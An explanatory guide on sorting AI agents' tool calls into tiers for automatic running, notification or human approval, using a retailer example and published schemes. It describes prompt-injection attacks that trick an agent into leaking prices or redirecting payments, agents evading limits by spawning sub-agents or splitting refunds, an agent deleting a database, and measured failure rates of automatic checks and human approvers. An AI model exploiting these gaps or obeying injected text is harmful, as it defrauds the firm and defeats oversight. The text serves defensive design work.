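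With an unknown agent, the content of the message matters most. Asking for a price list rates a 1 if the request reveals nothing and commits the retailer to nothing. Sending a customer's address and asking the agent to "arrange whatever she needs" rates a 4, because nobody can predict what will follow.

An organisation can avoid some of these ratings by keeping agents apart. According to IMDA, the pharmaceutical company MSD by default restricts agents in vendors' software to each vendor's own platform. The vendors have tested their agents there, but may not have tested actions that cross into another system.

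#### A threshold for other agents

The retailer's threshold could be:

The rating for other agents is 4 if the call changes another agent's standing instructions, removes one of its limits or gives it authority with no expiry date. For any other call, the rating is 1 if the retailer's software rates every call the recipient makes and applies the limits of whoever started the task. If the software doesn't do both, the rating is the highest that anything the recipient could do in response would get in any category.

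The last sentence applies even when software checks every call, because a changed instruction affects everything the recipient does afterward. Creating a temporary agent with inherited limits can still rate a 1.

In the chair example, the note in shared memory would rate a 1 if software checks the purchasing agent's orders. That check would give the £12,000 order a money rating of 3, but the order might still run. The retailer can prevent the mistake more easily by having the purchasing agent read stock levels from the warehouse database. IMDA recommends limiting shared memory and having agents communicate through fixed formats instead of free text. The approval software should never take its figures from a memory that agents can edit, because a wrong note could lower an action's tier.

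Preventing some failures requires a decision about who is in charge. In another of IMDA's examples, a retailer's customer support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while its revenue protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold. Both follow their instructions, but the customer is promised a refund that the retailer won't pay. The retailer should make the support agent check the refund limit before it writes to the customer, and send the case to a person if the two agents still disagree.

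### Accumulation

Suppose the retailer requires approval for any refund above £100. An agent that makes 200 refunds of £90 pays out £18,000 without any review. The retailer would rate a single refund of £18,000 a 3 for money, but it rates each £90 refund a 1.

Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem. At £50, the same fraud needs 360 refunds of £50, while the approver has many more genuine refunds to check. The retailer needs limits on running totals. Its usual 100 refunds a day come to about £4,000. If it has divided that work equally between two agents, its limits could be:

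| Limit without approval | Effect on 200 refunds of £90 in one day | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| £5,000 a day across all agents | Software holds the 56th refund, after £4,950 | Smaller thefts spread over many days |
| £200 to one payee in any 30 days | If they all go to one account, software holds the third, after £180 | Thefts that use many accounts |
| £3,000 a day for one agent and any agents it creates | If one agent makes them all, software holds the 34th, after £2,970 | Errors that affect both agents |

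The figures assume no other refunds that day, so in practice the daily limits would stop the series sooner.

Each limit stops some fraud that the others would miss. A fraudster with 200 accounts can avoid the payee limit but not the daily limits. A patient fraudster could take the £1,000 a day between normal refunds and the daily limit, which adds up to £30,000 in a month. Adding a limit of £130,000 a month, when normal refunds are £120,000, would reduce that to £10,000.

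The retailer has to set its limits on running totals according to its normal volume. It cannot use its £50,000 money threshold, because ordinary refunds add up to more than that by the thirteenth day of every month. A product recall could push the total over a limit for good reasons, in which case a manager can raise the limit for a few days.

The rule for classification is then short:

A call that would take a running total over its limit is high-impact, whatever its own rating.

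The approver has to see the total for the series as well as the individual action. If the screen shows only a £90 refund to a plausible customer, she will approve it and then approve the next one too.

#### Keeping the totals

An agent can get around a limit by creating new agents if each one's count starts from zero. Muruaga's design limits irreversible effects, the number of handovers and other things, and counts what the parent agent has already used against each new agent's limits. This may not be enough if an agent creates several others at once. For example, an agent that has used £1,000 of its £3,000 could create two others, each with £2,000 left, and together they could spend £4,000. The retailer should therefore keep one total for an agent and everything it creates. The software should add each refund to the total before paying it, so that two simultaneous refunds cannot both use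 the last £90.

The totals must also carry over between conversations, because a fraudster can easily open 200 conversations and ask for £90 in each. Muruaga's security model excludes this case by assuming that an attacker cannot operate across sessions.

A limit on the number of calls is weaker than a limit on their effect. The Five Eyes agencies and IMDA both recommend rate limits, which help against runaway agents. But a limit of 20 an hour would still let all 200 refunds through in ten hours. The ceiling on Terminal 3's payroll agent limits the effect itself by allowing only base salaries plus a margin.

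Other effects accumulate too. Under the retailer's data threshold, the agent can freely read the records of up to 20 people at a time, so 1,500 reads could cover 30,000 customers. The software should count how many different people's records an agent reads in a day and how many records it deletes.

### Combination

Two permitted actions can together have an effect that neither could have alone. Suppose the retailer's agent may read a list of the prices the retailer pays suppliers. The list contains no personal details and the source is approved, so reading it rates a 1. The agent may also email customers. A customer who works for a competitor could trick the agent into including the list in its reply, which would disclose the retailer's buying prices.

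OpenAI warns that an agent with both access to sensitive data and the ability to send external messages could disclose that data, and recommends testing such combinations. Requiring approval for emails may not be enough, because the agent might have another permitted way to send the data out, such as filling in a web form.

Muruaga's software keeps a history of each session and refuses any action that would complete a banned combination. He tested it by inserting the attacker's call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so the result did not depend on whether the model resisted the attack. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks and attacks, successful data theft fell from between 75 and 100 per cent to zero in all four domains. This mainly shows that the software enforces its list, which covers only the combinations somebody thought to ban. The drop in task completion is more informative.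 It was 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another. These results come from an independent researcher testing his own system.

#### Meta's Rule of Two

A simpler approach is to restrict combinations of abilities before the agent starts. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) aims to prevent the worst effects of prompt injection. It says that within one session an agent should have at most two of these properties:

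- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three in a single session must not operate autonomously. It needs supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

The retailer's agent has all three properties, since it reads emails from strangers, looks up orders, and sends replies and refunds. Taken literally, the rule requires supervision of every customer conversation. The retailer could instead weaken the properties. It could limit each session to the records of the customer who wrote, so that an injected instruction cannot obtain anyone else's address. It could also allow refunds only to the card used for the purchase, which would prevent an attacker from redirecting the money. Whether these limits satisfy the rule is debatable, but they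 remove most of what an attacker would want.

The rule is easy to remember, and a developer can apply it without estimating any probabilities. But it deals with only one type of attack, and Meta says it does not protect against agents' mistakes, hallucinations or excessive privileges. Under the rule, an agent that handles only trusted material, such as the internal company coding agent in Meta's example, may access and change production systems without supervision. Grigorev's agent deleted his database without any sign of an attacker, so the rule would not have helped him. The rule also does not depend on amounts, so it would not prevent 200 mistaken refunds.

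Meta also acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning without reading it. The rule has another gap when agents work together. One agent might read strangers' emails and private orders but be unable to send anything, while another can send messages but has no access to private data. Each passes the test alone, but if the first can write to the second, the pair has all three properties. The retailer should therefore apply the rule to every group of agents that exchange messages or share a memory, and treat a note from an earlier session as untrustworthy if it came from an untrustworthy source.

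#### A rule for what the agent has already read

The Rule of Two is useful for designing an agent, but the retailer also needs a rule for the individual call:

A call that sends information outside the retailer rates a 4 for data if the task has read anything confidential that the recipient has no right to see. The record of what the task has read passes to any agent, note or later session that continues the task. Calls that use approved templates containing only the recipient's own details are exempt.

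An agent that has read only one customer's order can reply to her without approval, because she may see that order. An agent that has read the supplier price list cannot email a customer without approval. If the customer service agent often needs approval for this reason, the retailer should stop giving it access to the list.

Negotiating with a supplier is a borderline case. The agent has read quotes from three timber firms and writes to one of them to ask for a lower price. The email rates a 4 even if it doesn't mention the other quotes, because software cannot reliably tell whether a paraphrase reveals one. A buyer can read a single email in a minute, but if the retailer negotiates every day, the buyer could instead set a target price and have a fresh session write the email, with access only to that target and the firm's own quote.

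## Assigning tiers in operation and deciding who approves

The retailer's agent makes 5,000 calls a day, or about one every 17 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to apply the thresholds by hand. Software therefore has to assign the tier after the agent requests a call and before the tool runs. The software needs a register of known actions, fixed rules for rating each one, and an instruction for handling any action not in the register.

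### The register and its rules

Some of the retailer's entries might look like this:

| Action | What the software looks up first | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Read customer orders | How many people the result covers, and whether it includes passwords, card numbers or health details | 1 for up to 20 people and no such details; otherwise 3 or 4 |
| Refund to the original card | The amount and the running totals | 1 below £500; 4 if a total would go over its limit |
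| Change a supplier's bank details | The most the retailer paid this supplier in any month of the past year, and what it owes before the next check | 4 if either figure is £50,000 or more, or if there is no payment history; otherwise 2 or 3 |
| Email a customer | Whether the text matches an approved template, and what the task has read | 1 for a template; otherwise it depends on the text |
| Change the agent's own permissions | Nothing | Forbidden |
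| Anything else | Nothing | 4 |

For each call, the software goes through five steps:

1. It refuses the call if the register forbids the action.
2. It holds the call for a person if the register doesn't list the action.
3. Otherwise it looks up the facts, rates the call in the seven categories and takes the highest rating.
4. It raises the tier if a running total or something the task has already read requires that.
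5. It runs or holds the call, and logs the ratings.

The order resembles the "Approval Gate" in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026). Rules that deny an action come first, then rules that allow low-risk actions, and a person decides on whatever is left. Denials have to come first because rules that allow actions tend to be broad. Otherwise, a rule that lets the agent edit any file in a folder would also let it edit the backup settings in that folder.

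The software should take these facts from the retailer's own systems, because the agent may have misread an invoice.

AWS recommends adding signals about each request, such as the time of day, its source and how often similar requests have arrived. A change of bank details at 3 am, two minutes after another one, is suspicious. These signals concern likelihood, so the retailer should let them raise a tier but never lower one.

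Under the last row of the register, every new function in a tool waits for approval until somebody rates it, even if it only changes the colour of a label. People will find this row the most annoying. *AgentTrust*, by contrast, runs an action by default if none of its 170 rules matches it and nothing about it looks risky, although an operator can change this setting.

The paper's results give some reason to choose a more cautious default. A simple list of 50 dangerous patterns, used for comparison, missed 88.4 per cent of the actions that it should have blocked. An early version of AgentTrust with 22 rules gave the right verdict in 44.3 per cent of scenarios, and a version with 68 rules did so in 94.0 per cent. The developer used the same scenarios to improve the rules, so the second figure overstates how well they would work on new ones. But someone reading only the 22 rules could not have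 told how much they missed. With a cautious default, a gap in the register causes a delay instead of a loss. The retailer can avoid most of the delays by running the register over a recorded day of calls before launch and adding entries for the common harmless ones.

### Letting a model help with the rating

Fixed rules work well for amounts and addresses but poorly for prose, because no list of phrases can cover every way an email might promise a refund or admit that a chair injured somebody. A language model can read the email, which is a reason to have one rate every tool call.

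AWS objects to relying on a model to rate a request's risk if the model has read the untrusted content behind the request, because hostile text could lead it to rate the request as low-risk. For example, a fraudster's email about new bank details might describe the change as a routine correction that the accounts team has already agreed to, which could mislead both the agent and the rating model if both read it. AWS therefore wants fixed logic to make the final decision, with a model's rating as an optional input that the fixed logic checks again.

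Another approach is to control the rating model's input. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that checks a coding agent's actions. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but no web pages, file contents or explanations from the agent. This suits a coding agent because the agent is meant to do what the user wants. At the retailer, the messages come from customers and from strangers who claim to be suppliers, so the same filter would keep the text that the retailer can't trust.

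A model can also recognise a danger and still act badly. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, ran agents through simulated tasks and kept 328 runs in which an agent had done something risky. In one scenario the user has a nearly full disk, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter. They turned each run into three tests and gave them to nine models:

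| Test | What the model had to do | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Say whether a short, general description of the action was risky | Over 98% for every model |
| Identification | Say whether the full record of the run was risky | 60–88% |
| Execution | Take over just before the risky step and finish the task safely | 5–26% |

Every case was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored perfectly on the first two tests. Another language model simulated the tools and graded the third test, and only its top mark counted as a pass. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, and newer ones may do better. Even so, the drop between the second and third tests is a good reason not to let an agent rate its own proposed actions.

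Tang and colleagues tested a separate check in which a second copy of the same model criticised each proposed action, after another step had rewritten the record as a short general description. Across eight models, the check raised the average pass rate on the execution test from 14 to 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for safety instructions in the agent's prompt alone. The agents remained about as helpful, so the check was not simply rejecting everything. But the agents still did something risky in about three cases out of ten, which is too many for the check to be the only safeguard on an £80,000 payment.

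AgentTrust tested rules and a model together. It gives each action one of four verdicts: allow, warn (the action runs with a warning), block, or review by a person or a second policy. In the combined version, a block from the rules stands. For everything else, a model gives a second opinion and the stricter verdict wins. These are the results on 300 scenarios, of which 129 called for a block and 133 were safe:

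| Method | Dangerous actions allowed | Safe actions flagged | Correct verdicts | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 7 (5.4%) | 3 (2.3%) | 95.0% | 0.002 seconds |
| Model only | 3 (2.3%) | 10 (7.5%) | 82.3% | 1.3 seconds |
| Rules and model | 1 (0.8%) | 12 (9.0%) | 88.0% | 1.5 seconds |

Rules alone score best overall, but a firm that considers one severe error worse than ten delays would choose the combination. The retailer could save time by using the model only when a call contains free text.

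These figures are weak evidence of how well the system would work elsewhere. The difference in missed dangers is six actions, and the independent researcher who built the system also labelled the scenarios. On a second set of 630 scenarios, adding the model cut misses from 6.4 to 0.3 per cent, but the researcher had already added rules for cases the system initially got wrong in that set.

The rules assigned the right level of risk in only 73.7 per cent of the 300 scenarios, though they gave the right verdict far more often. In a slightly different configuration, about half of the mismatches in risk level were between "high" and "critical". Confusing these two levels does no harm if both lead to a block. But the retailer treats tiers 3 and 4 differently, so the line between them should, wherever possible, be something that software can check, such as a £50,000 limit.

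### What happens in each tier

| Handling | Which calls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Run and log | The highest rating is 1 or 2 | Refunding £40 to the card that paid |
| Run and notify | The highest rating is 3 | Refusing a customer's £900 refund |
| Wait for approval | The highest rating is 4, a running total would go over its limit, or the register doesn't list the action | Changing a large supplier's bank details |
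| Forbid | A few actions that the retailer never wants an agent to take | Changing its own permissions |

The first three match the autonomous, notify and approve tiers in AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*. AWS recommends enforcing the tiers at the gateway that every call passes through, so the agent cannot skip the check.

A notification is useful only if the person who receives it can still act on it. A manager who learns the same afternoon that a £900 refund was wrongly refused can write to the customer before the customer has to borrow money. For a £12,000 furniture order, the notice has to arrive before the supplier starts cutting wood. The retailer could hold such an order for thirty minutes and place it if nobody objects. If nobody reads the notices until Monday, the retailer is in effect only logging these calls.

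Forbidding an action differs from requiring approval because no approver can allow it, even if she is busy or trusting. In Claude Code, the automatic check should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The retailer can likewise forbid its agent to change the backup settings. An engineer who needs to change them has her own login, so the agent never needs the permission.

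The Five Eyes agencies also suggest requiring several agents to agree before a moderate-stakes action runs, and adding a person when the stakes are high. At the retailer, this could apply to calls rated 3. If three agents each miss one bad call in ten, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one bad call in 1,000. But three copies of one model that read the same email will tend to make the same mistake, so all three could miss close to one in ten.

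The second check that Tang and colleagues tested used the same model as the agent and still prevented many errors, so requiring agreement between agents probably helps against carelessness. It would help more against a deceptive email if the agents saw different information. For example, one could read the email while another saw only the supplier's record and the proposed change.

### The Dayos help desk

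Dayos sorted its IT tickets into tiers by asking how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it and whether a person could realistically oversee the work. CIO Dive (2026) carries the company's press release, which describes what happens in each tier:

| Tier | Share of tickets | Types of ticket | Handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status enquiries | The agent proposes an action and carries it out once somebody confirms. It records its reasoning and a confidence score for a biweekly audit. |
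| 2 | 30% | Updates to the chart of accounts, corrections to links between systems, failed connections | The agent checks logs and connected systems, finds the probable cause and proposes a fix. A qualified engineer signs off before anything runs. |
| 3 | 10% | Production deployments, security changes, permission modifications | The agent takes no action on its own. |

The middle tier is the best part of the design because the agent does the slow work of searching logs and the engineer gets a written diagnosis to judge. However, Dayos's figures are shares of tickets, and one diagnosis might take dozens of tool calls. The retailer therefore cannot use Dayos's 10 per cent to work out how many of its calls to hold.

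Password resets belong in the lowest tier only if the link goes to an address or phone number already on file. If the agent sends it to a new number because the person writing the ticket claims to be an employee who lost her phone, that person can then do anything the employee's account allows, which for a payroll manager includes paying people. The confirmation step may not help, because no engineer handles these tickets and the person who confirms is presumably the one who asked, so an impostor could simply confirm the request.

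Putting all access requests in the low tier is harder to defend, because they overlap with the permission modifications in tier 3. The agent could grant a request that says "I need access to the payroll folder" but would have to wait for a person if the employee wrote "please change my permissions on the payroll folder." Reversibility doesn't justify the low tier either. If "biweekly" means every two weeks, a wrong grant could go unseen by an auditor for fourteen days, long enough for someone to copy the whole folder.

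Dayos could fix this by assigning tiers according to the access each ticket would grant. The agent could handle requests for access that the employee's role already allows, provided the access expires on a set date, and an engineer could handle the rest. The company's software restricts which tools the agent can call, which may already prevent the worst grants. But the press release gives no rule for separating harmless access requests from dangerous ones. It reports that Dayos saved $121,000 a year in licence fees, but it doesn't give an error rate for any tier.

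### How much review the retailer can afford

Suppose that the retailer's 5,000 daily calls break down as follows, and that an approver needs three minutes for each one:

| Type of call | Calls a day | Hours to review | Running total of hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| External messages and small payments | 130 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| Reversible writes | 850 | 42.5 | 50 |
| Reads | 4,000 | 200 | 250 |

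Reviewing the 20 severe calls takes one hour, which an existing employee could fit in. Adding the 130 messages and small payments brings the total to 7.5 hours, a full-time job. Reviewing the reversible writes as well would take six or seven people.

Under the baseline in AWS's guidance on human approval, the retailer would need one reviewer even for low-risk writes. AWS's guidance on tiers is more practical and allows low-risk, reversible actions to run without approval.

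The 130 include the day's 100 refunds. Reviewing all the refunds would take five hours and cost £75 at £15 an hour. The refund errors in the earlier example cost up to £80 a day, so the review would barely pay for itself even if the approver caught every mistake. Checking a sample of ten refunds a day would cost £7.50 and would still show whether the error rate was rising.

Three minutes is an average, and some of the severe calls need much longer. If five of the 20 require a ten-minute phone call to a supplier, the total rises from 60 to 95 minutes, which is still manageable.

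Few organisations know how many of their agents' tool calls are severe. The best public figures on a related measure, how many calls are irreversible, come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's API. Only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. Of all the calls sampled, about 80 per cent came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 per cent appeared to involve a person in some way.

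At the retailer, Anthropic's 0.8 per cent would be 40 calls a day. That percentage doesn't carry over directly, because almost half of Anthropic's sample was software engineering, where programmers can undo most edits. Anthropic gives an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action. By that standard, up to 150 of the retailer's daily calls, or 3 per cent, would count. Most of those are harmless, so the share of irreversible calls is also a poor guide to severity.

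Anthropic had its own model, Claude, classify the calls. Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its figure for human involvement as an upper bound. Claude also could not distinguish real actions from tests, and long coding sessions contributed many calls each. The study makes it plausible that only a small minority of calls need a person, but the retailer has to measure that share for its own calls.

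### What people do with approval prompts

A short queue is useful only if the approver reads the requests in it. The most evidence comes from Claude Code, which by default used to ask programmers for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic reported in an August 2026 announcement that users approve 97 per cent of these prompts. It gave a figure of 93 per cent in an earlier article.

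A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If 97 per cent of the commands were fine, a careful reviewer would approve 97 per cent of them. To find out whether reviewers are careless, somebody has to know which commands were bad.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. At some point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

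| | Dangerous commands stopped, of 1,053 |
|---|---|
| Testers | 143 (13.6%) |
| Anthropic's automatic check | 937 (89.0%) |
| Either of them | 943 (89.6%) |

The testers caught only six commands that the automatic check missed. They also got worse with repetition, stopping about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automatic check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were also working on somebody else's code and had nothing to lose. The retailer's accountant would have to explain a missing £80,000, so her catch rate should be higher than 13.6 per cent, though nobody has measured it.

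The decline after 50 prompts is a reason to keep the queue short. But even early in a session, testers let about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands through, so cutting the retailer's queue from 150 calls to 20 would not be enough if the requests were still hard to judge.

The form of an approval request may matter as much as the number of requests. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of permission prompts. This suggests that they read the plans. It doesn't show that they would catch more harmful ones, because people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to danger. A plan describes what will happen, while a command often means little to anyone who doesn't stop to work it out.

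People who see too many prompts also find ways to avoid them. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had created a standing rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover every script in a language such as Python, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

In its study of autonomy, Anthropic concludes that as Claude Code users gain experience, they move from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for users who had completed 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic argues against rules that require a person to approve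 every action.

That works for programming, where a user can stop the agent halfway through an edit and restore the old version, but nobody can stop a bank transfer halfway through. The finding supports running reversible calls without approval, not dropping approval for severe ones.

Automatic checks also miss actions they should block. When Anthropic tested an earlier version of its check on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what the user wanted, the check let 17 per cent of them through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic warned that the check could not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. When it made the check the default, it still advised users to review changes to such infrastructure themselves.

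### Choosing the approver and the evidence

The approver needs to understand the effect, have the authority to refuse, and be someone other than the person who asked. Because the retailer stores all seven ratings with each call, software can choose the right approver. A call rated 4 for money goes to the accounts team, one rated 4 for access goes to IT, and one rated 4 for legal duties goes to whoever normally signs contracts. The customer can confirm that she wants a refund, but she cannot approve it.

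For the few actions that could do the most harm, the retailer could require two approvers or a check through a separate channel, such as phoning a supplier on the number already on file. This call is a stronger check than having a second person read the same email.

AWS recommends that a review request contain the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and the history of the task. The agent's reasoning needs some care. Anthropic removes it before its automatic check because the agent could talk the checking model into a bad decision, and the check did worse in tests that included both the agent's messages and its tool results. A human approver may be just as easy to persuade. The retailer could show her the facts from its own records first, and the agent's explanation below them:

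> Change the bank account for Northgate Timber. The retailer's highest monthly payment to this supplier in the past year was £80,000. The request came from an email address this supplier has not used before. The retailer has never paid into the new account. Phone the supplier on the number in its record before approving.

This gives the approver something to check. If the screen showed only the supplier's reference number and the new account number, she could do little except trust the agent.

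Requests also arrive when nobody is at work. AWS recommends a time limit, after which the request goes to a second approver and then to a safe fallback, which usually means blocking the call. Blocking is safe for a bank-details change, because the supplier can wait until Monday. But if a disk will fill up tonight, doing nothing will stop the shop, so the retailer should name a different fallback, such as phoning the engineer on duty.

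Standing approvals can shorten the queue. The approver allows a specific pattern once, and later calls that match it run without further approval. AWS advises limiting each standing approval to a particular command, set of arguments or resource, and making sure people can audit and revoke it. "Reorder printer paper from this supplier, up to £200 a month" would be acceptable. "Allow all orders" would remove the person from every order the agent places, and AWS advises against issuing such broad approvals.

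### Signs that approval has stopped working

IMDA's latest version recommends monitoring how often people override the agent and how long they take to respond. The retailer's approval software already records both. These signs deserve attention:

| Sign | Possible cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals arrive within seconds | The approver isn't reading the requests | Whether she opened the supplier's record before deciding |
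| Almost no refusals | The agent is rarely wrong, or the approver accepts everything | Whether she catches a planted error |
| Standing approvals multiply | The queue is too long or full of trivial requests | Which approvals are broad, and who still needs them |
| Many requests time out | Nobody is on duty when the agent is busy | When requests arrive, and who was meant to answer |
| Nobody has revised a tier for a year | The register has not kept up with new tools or larger payments | When somebody last reviewed each entry |

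The most direct way to test the approvers is to plant errors. Once each working day, the software could add a false request to the queue, such as a bank-details change from a misspelled address, and block it from running even if approved. The approvers should know that such tests happen, but not when. If they catch all of the first 30, which takes six weeks, the retailer can be 95 per cent confident that they miss fewer than about one in ten errors of that kind. If they miss several, the retailer should change the approval screen, add a phone call or have software delay payments to new accounts.

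AWS also suggests adjusting the tier thresholds when reviewers show signs of fatigue. This makes sense if the approver keeps seeing calls that could do no serious harm, but not for a call that could send £80,000 to a stranger. The retailer would do better to shorten the queue by giving the agent less to do, for instance by having suppliers enter new bank details on a form that goes straight to the accounts team.

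## Why organisations classify the same action differently

When the retailer's agent emails a customer to confirm that her sofa will arrive on Friday, the text matches an approved template, so the call rates a 1 and runs. Stanford University's *Know Your Risks*, a guide to agentic AI for the university's own community, recommends human approval for external communications, so the same email would wait for a person. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, which covers Australian government agencies, gives "mass notifications" as an example of what a person should approve beforehand, which suggests a single email could go out without approval.

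Organisations sometimes classify the same action differently because a mistake would do more damage in one than in another. In other cases, they differ only because they measure different things or count different people's losses. Asking whether two organisations would still disagree if they used the same definitions can help tell these cases apart.

### Published schemes compared

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook produced with the consultancy Capgemini, proposes an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP), a written authorisation for one agent system in one workflow. The research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) sorts agents into four levels of autonomy, which IT-Online describes in full. A guide for security leaders sorts actions into five classes: read, write, send, spend and delete. The table lists these alongside the schemes from the Five Eyes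 agencies, Singapore, AWS and Microsoft.

| Issuer | What it rates | Factors | Actions it names for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners | Actions | Impact, likelihood, reversibility | System resets, network egress, deletion of critical records |
| IMDA (Singapore) | Use cases, and actions for approval | Stakes, reversibility, unusual behaviour, the user's own limits | Editing sensitive data, permanent deletion, sending communications, payments |
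| World Economic Forum | One deployment, with a register of its consequential events | Autonomy, authority, tools, context, type of harm | Each deployment's owners write their own list |
| Gartner, as IT-Online describes it | Agents | Autonomy | Every action by a Level 3 agent |
| Stanford University | AI systems | Data sensitivity, ability to act, influence on decisions, external exposure, autonomy | External communications, permission changes, publishing, spending, deletions, deployments, updates to systems of record |
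| Digital Transformation Agency (Australia) | Actions in some places, tools in another | Sensitivity, reversibility, risk, impact | Payments, entitlements, mass notifications |
| AWS | Types of action | Impact, reversibility, signals about the request | Financial transactions, data deletion, external communications |
| Microsoft's GitHub training unit | Code changes | The folder that the file is in | Changes to workflow, infrastructure and security files |
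| Guide for security leaders | Classes of action within a workflow | Cost of a mistake, whether anyone can undo it | Anything with a wide reach or no quick way to undo it |

Even one company can rate different things in different places. AWS's guidance on oversight sorts actions into tiers, while a post on AWS's architecture blog sorts agents into tiers based on each agent's score. Microsoft's training unit rates code changes, but Claw Times reports that Microsoft rates whole scenarios for agents that staff build on its Power Platform. Those ratings depend on how widely people share the agent, how sensitive its data is and how much its actions matter.

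The companies in IMDA's case studies differ in the same way. Dayos rated types of IT ticket. MSD gives each agent one of five levels of agency, which determines how much review the agent gets before launch. OCBC, a Singapore bank, limits its agents to narrow tasks, such as extracting figures from customers' documents and drafting memos, and leaves the decisions to people. Dayos reports that 10 per cent of its tickets are in the top tier, but that figure isn't comparable with a share of MSD's agents because it counts tickets, not agents.

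Stanford ties its tiers to its own classes of data. An AI system is High if, for example, it can change the university's administrative data or patients' health information, or can take actions that are hard to reverse. A company without the same data classes could not copy the tiers directly. Some systems also fall into two tiers at once, because a system only has to meet one of a tier's conditions. An agent that handles only Low Risk data but can publish it irreversibly meets one condition for Low and one for High. Assessors presumably choose High, but the guide has no rule for this.

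#### Singapore's four checkpoints

IMDA suggests requiring human approval in four situations, each of which measures something different:

| Checkpoint | IMDA's examples | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes actions and decisions | Editing sensitive data, making a final decision in health care or law, doing something that may trigger liability | Impact |
| Irreversible actions | Permanently deleting data, sending communications, making payments | Reversibility |
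| Unusual behaviour | Opening a database outside the agent's work, choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median | Likelihood of an error |
| Limits set by the user | Approving purchases above a certain amount | Risk appetite |

This list works well as a set of reasons to pause an agent, because a strange route might be the first sign that somebody has tampered with the agent. It works less well as a definition of high impact, because the strange route might waste only £15 of diesel, and a £5 payment is as irreversible as one for £500,000. If a firm reports that its agent stopped at 400 checkpoints last month, an outsider can't tell whether those stops prevented serious errors or only minor ones, such as long drives.

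#### Three terms in the Australian addendum

Two agencies could both follow the addendum that the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) published in June and still treat the same action differently, because the guidance uses different terms for the actions that need human control. The addendum requires agencies to maintain human oversight, including letting people intervene in "irreversible or high-risk actions". The background material recommends prior approval for "sensitive actions", and the Digital Transformation Agency's design advice adds approvals for "high-impact tools".

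If one payment tool makes both A$50 refunds and A$5 million grants, an agency that rates tools has to treat both payments alike, while one that rates actions can hold only the grant for approval. The addendum is also unclear about whether sampling actions afterwards counts as oversight. The background material lists it as a form of oversight, but the Digital Transformation Agency's mandatory criterion calls for a person either to approve actions or to supervise the agent.

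### When the rating includes autonomy

Gartner's levels describe what an agent may do and how closely people control it:

| Level | What the agent does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Observe | Reads defined data sources and shows results only to the user who asked | Use the results |
| 2. Advise | Drafts or recommends, with read-only access | Review everything and carry out the actions |
| 3. Act with approval | Changes data, sends messages or alters settings | Approve every action first |
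| 4. Act autonomously | Acts within set limits | Review exceptions, logs and overall results |

Gartner analyst Shiva Varma says organisations must assess autonomy separately from the scope of an agent's access, according to longform.social. He describes the four levels as covering autonomy only, but by IMDA's definitions they cover both autonomy and action-space. Moving from Level 2 to Level 3 enlarges an agent's action-space by letting it change things, while moving from Level 3 to Level 4 changes only how closely people control it.

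Schemes that mix the two can therefore contradict each other. For example, the agent that reads the retailer's stock figures all night works without supervision. If it shows the results only to the manager who asked for them, Gartner would put it at Level 1, the lowest. TrustX ARC would put it in the High tier because nobody oversees it in real time. This disagreement comes purely from the schemes' definitions, since the agent and the damage it could do are the same under both.

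Gartner's levels are useful for deciding how thoroughly to test and monitor an agent. The retailer can't use them to decide which actions need approval, because choosing between Level 3 and Level 4 already determines whether a person must approve the agent's actions in general. At Level 3, a person would have to approve both an £80,000 change of bank details and a corrected spelling in a delivery note. At Level 4, both could go ahead without approval unless the retailer had set a separate limit.

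The scheme on AWS's blog has a similar problem. It gives an agent more freedom as its score rises, but a good record only makes an error less likely and does not reduce its impact. Every new agent starts in the lowest of four tiers, where it can only read and list data, however well it did in tests. A score of 41 to 70 lets it make changes, with human approval for high-risk ones. Above 90, it has full access, and people only audit its actions afterwards. Fifteen per cent of the score is for efficiency, so an agent could be allowed to change bank details without prior approval partly because it avoids unnecessary retries.

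### A wrong payment of £10,000

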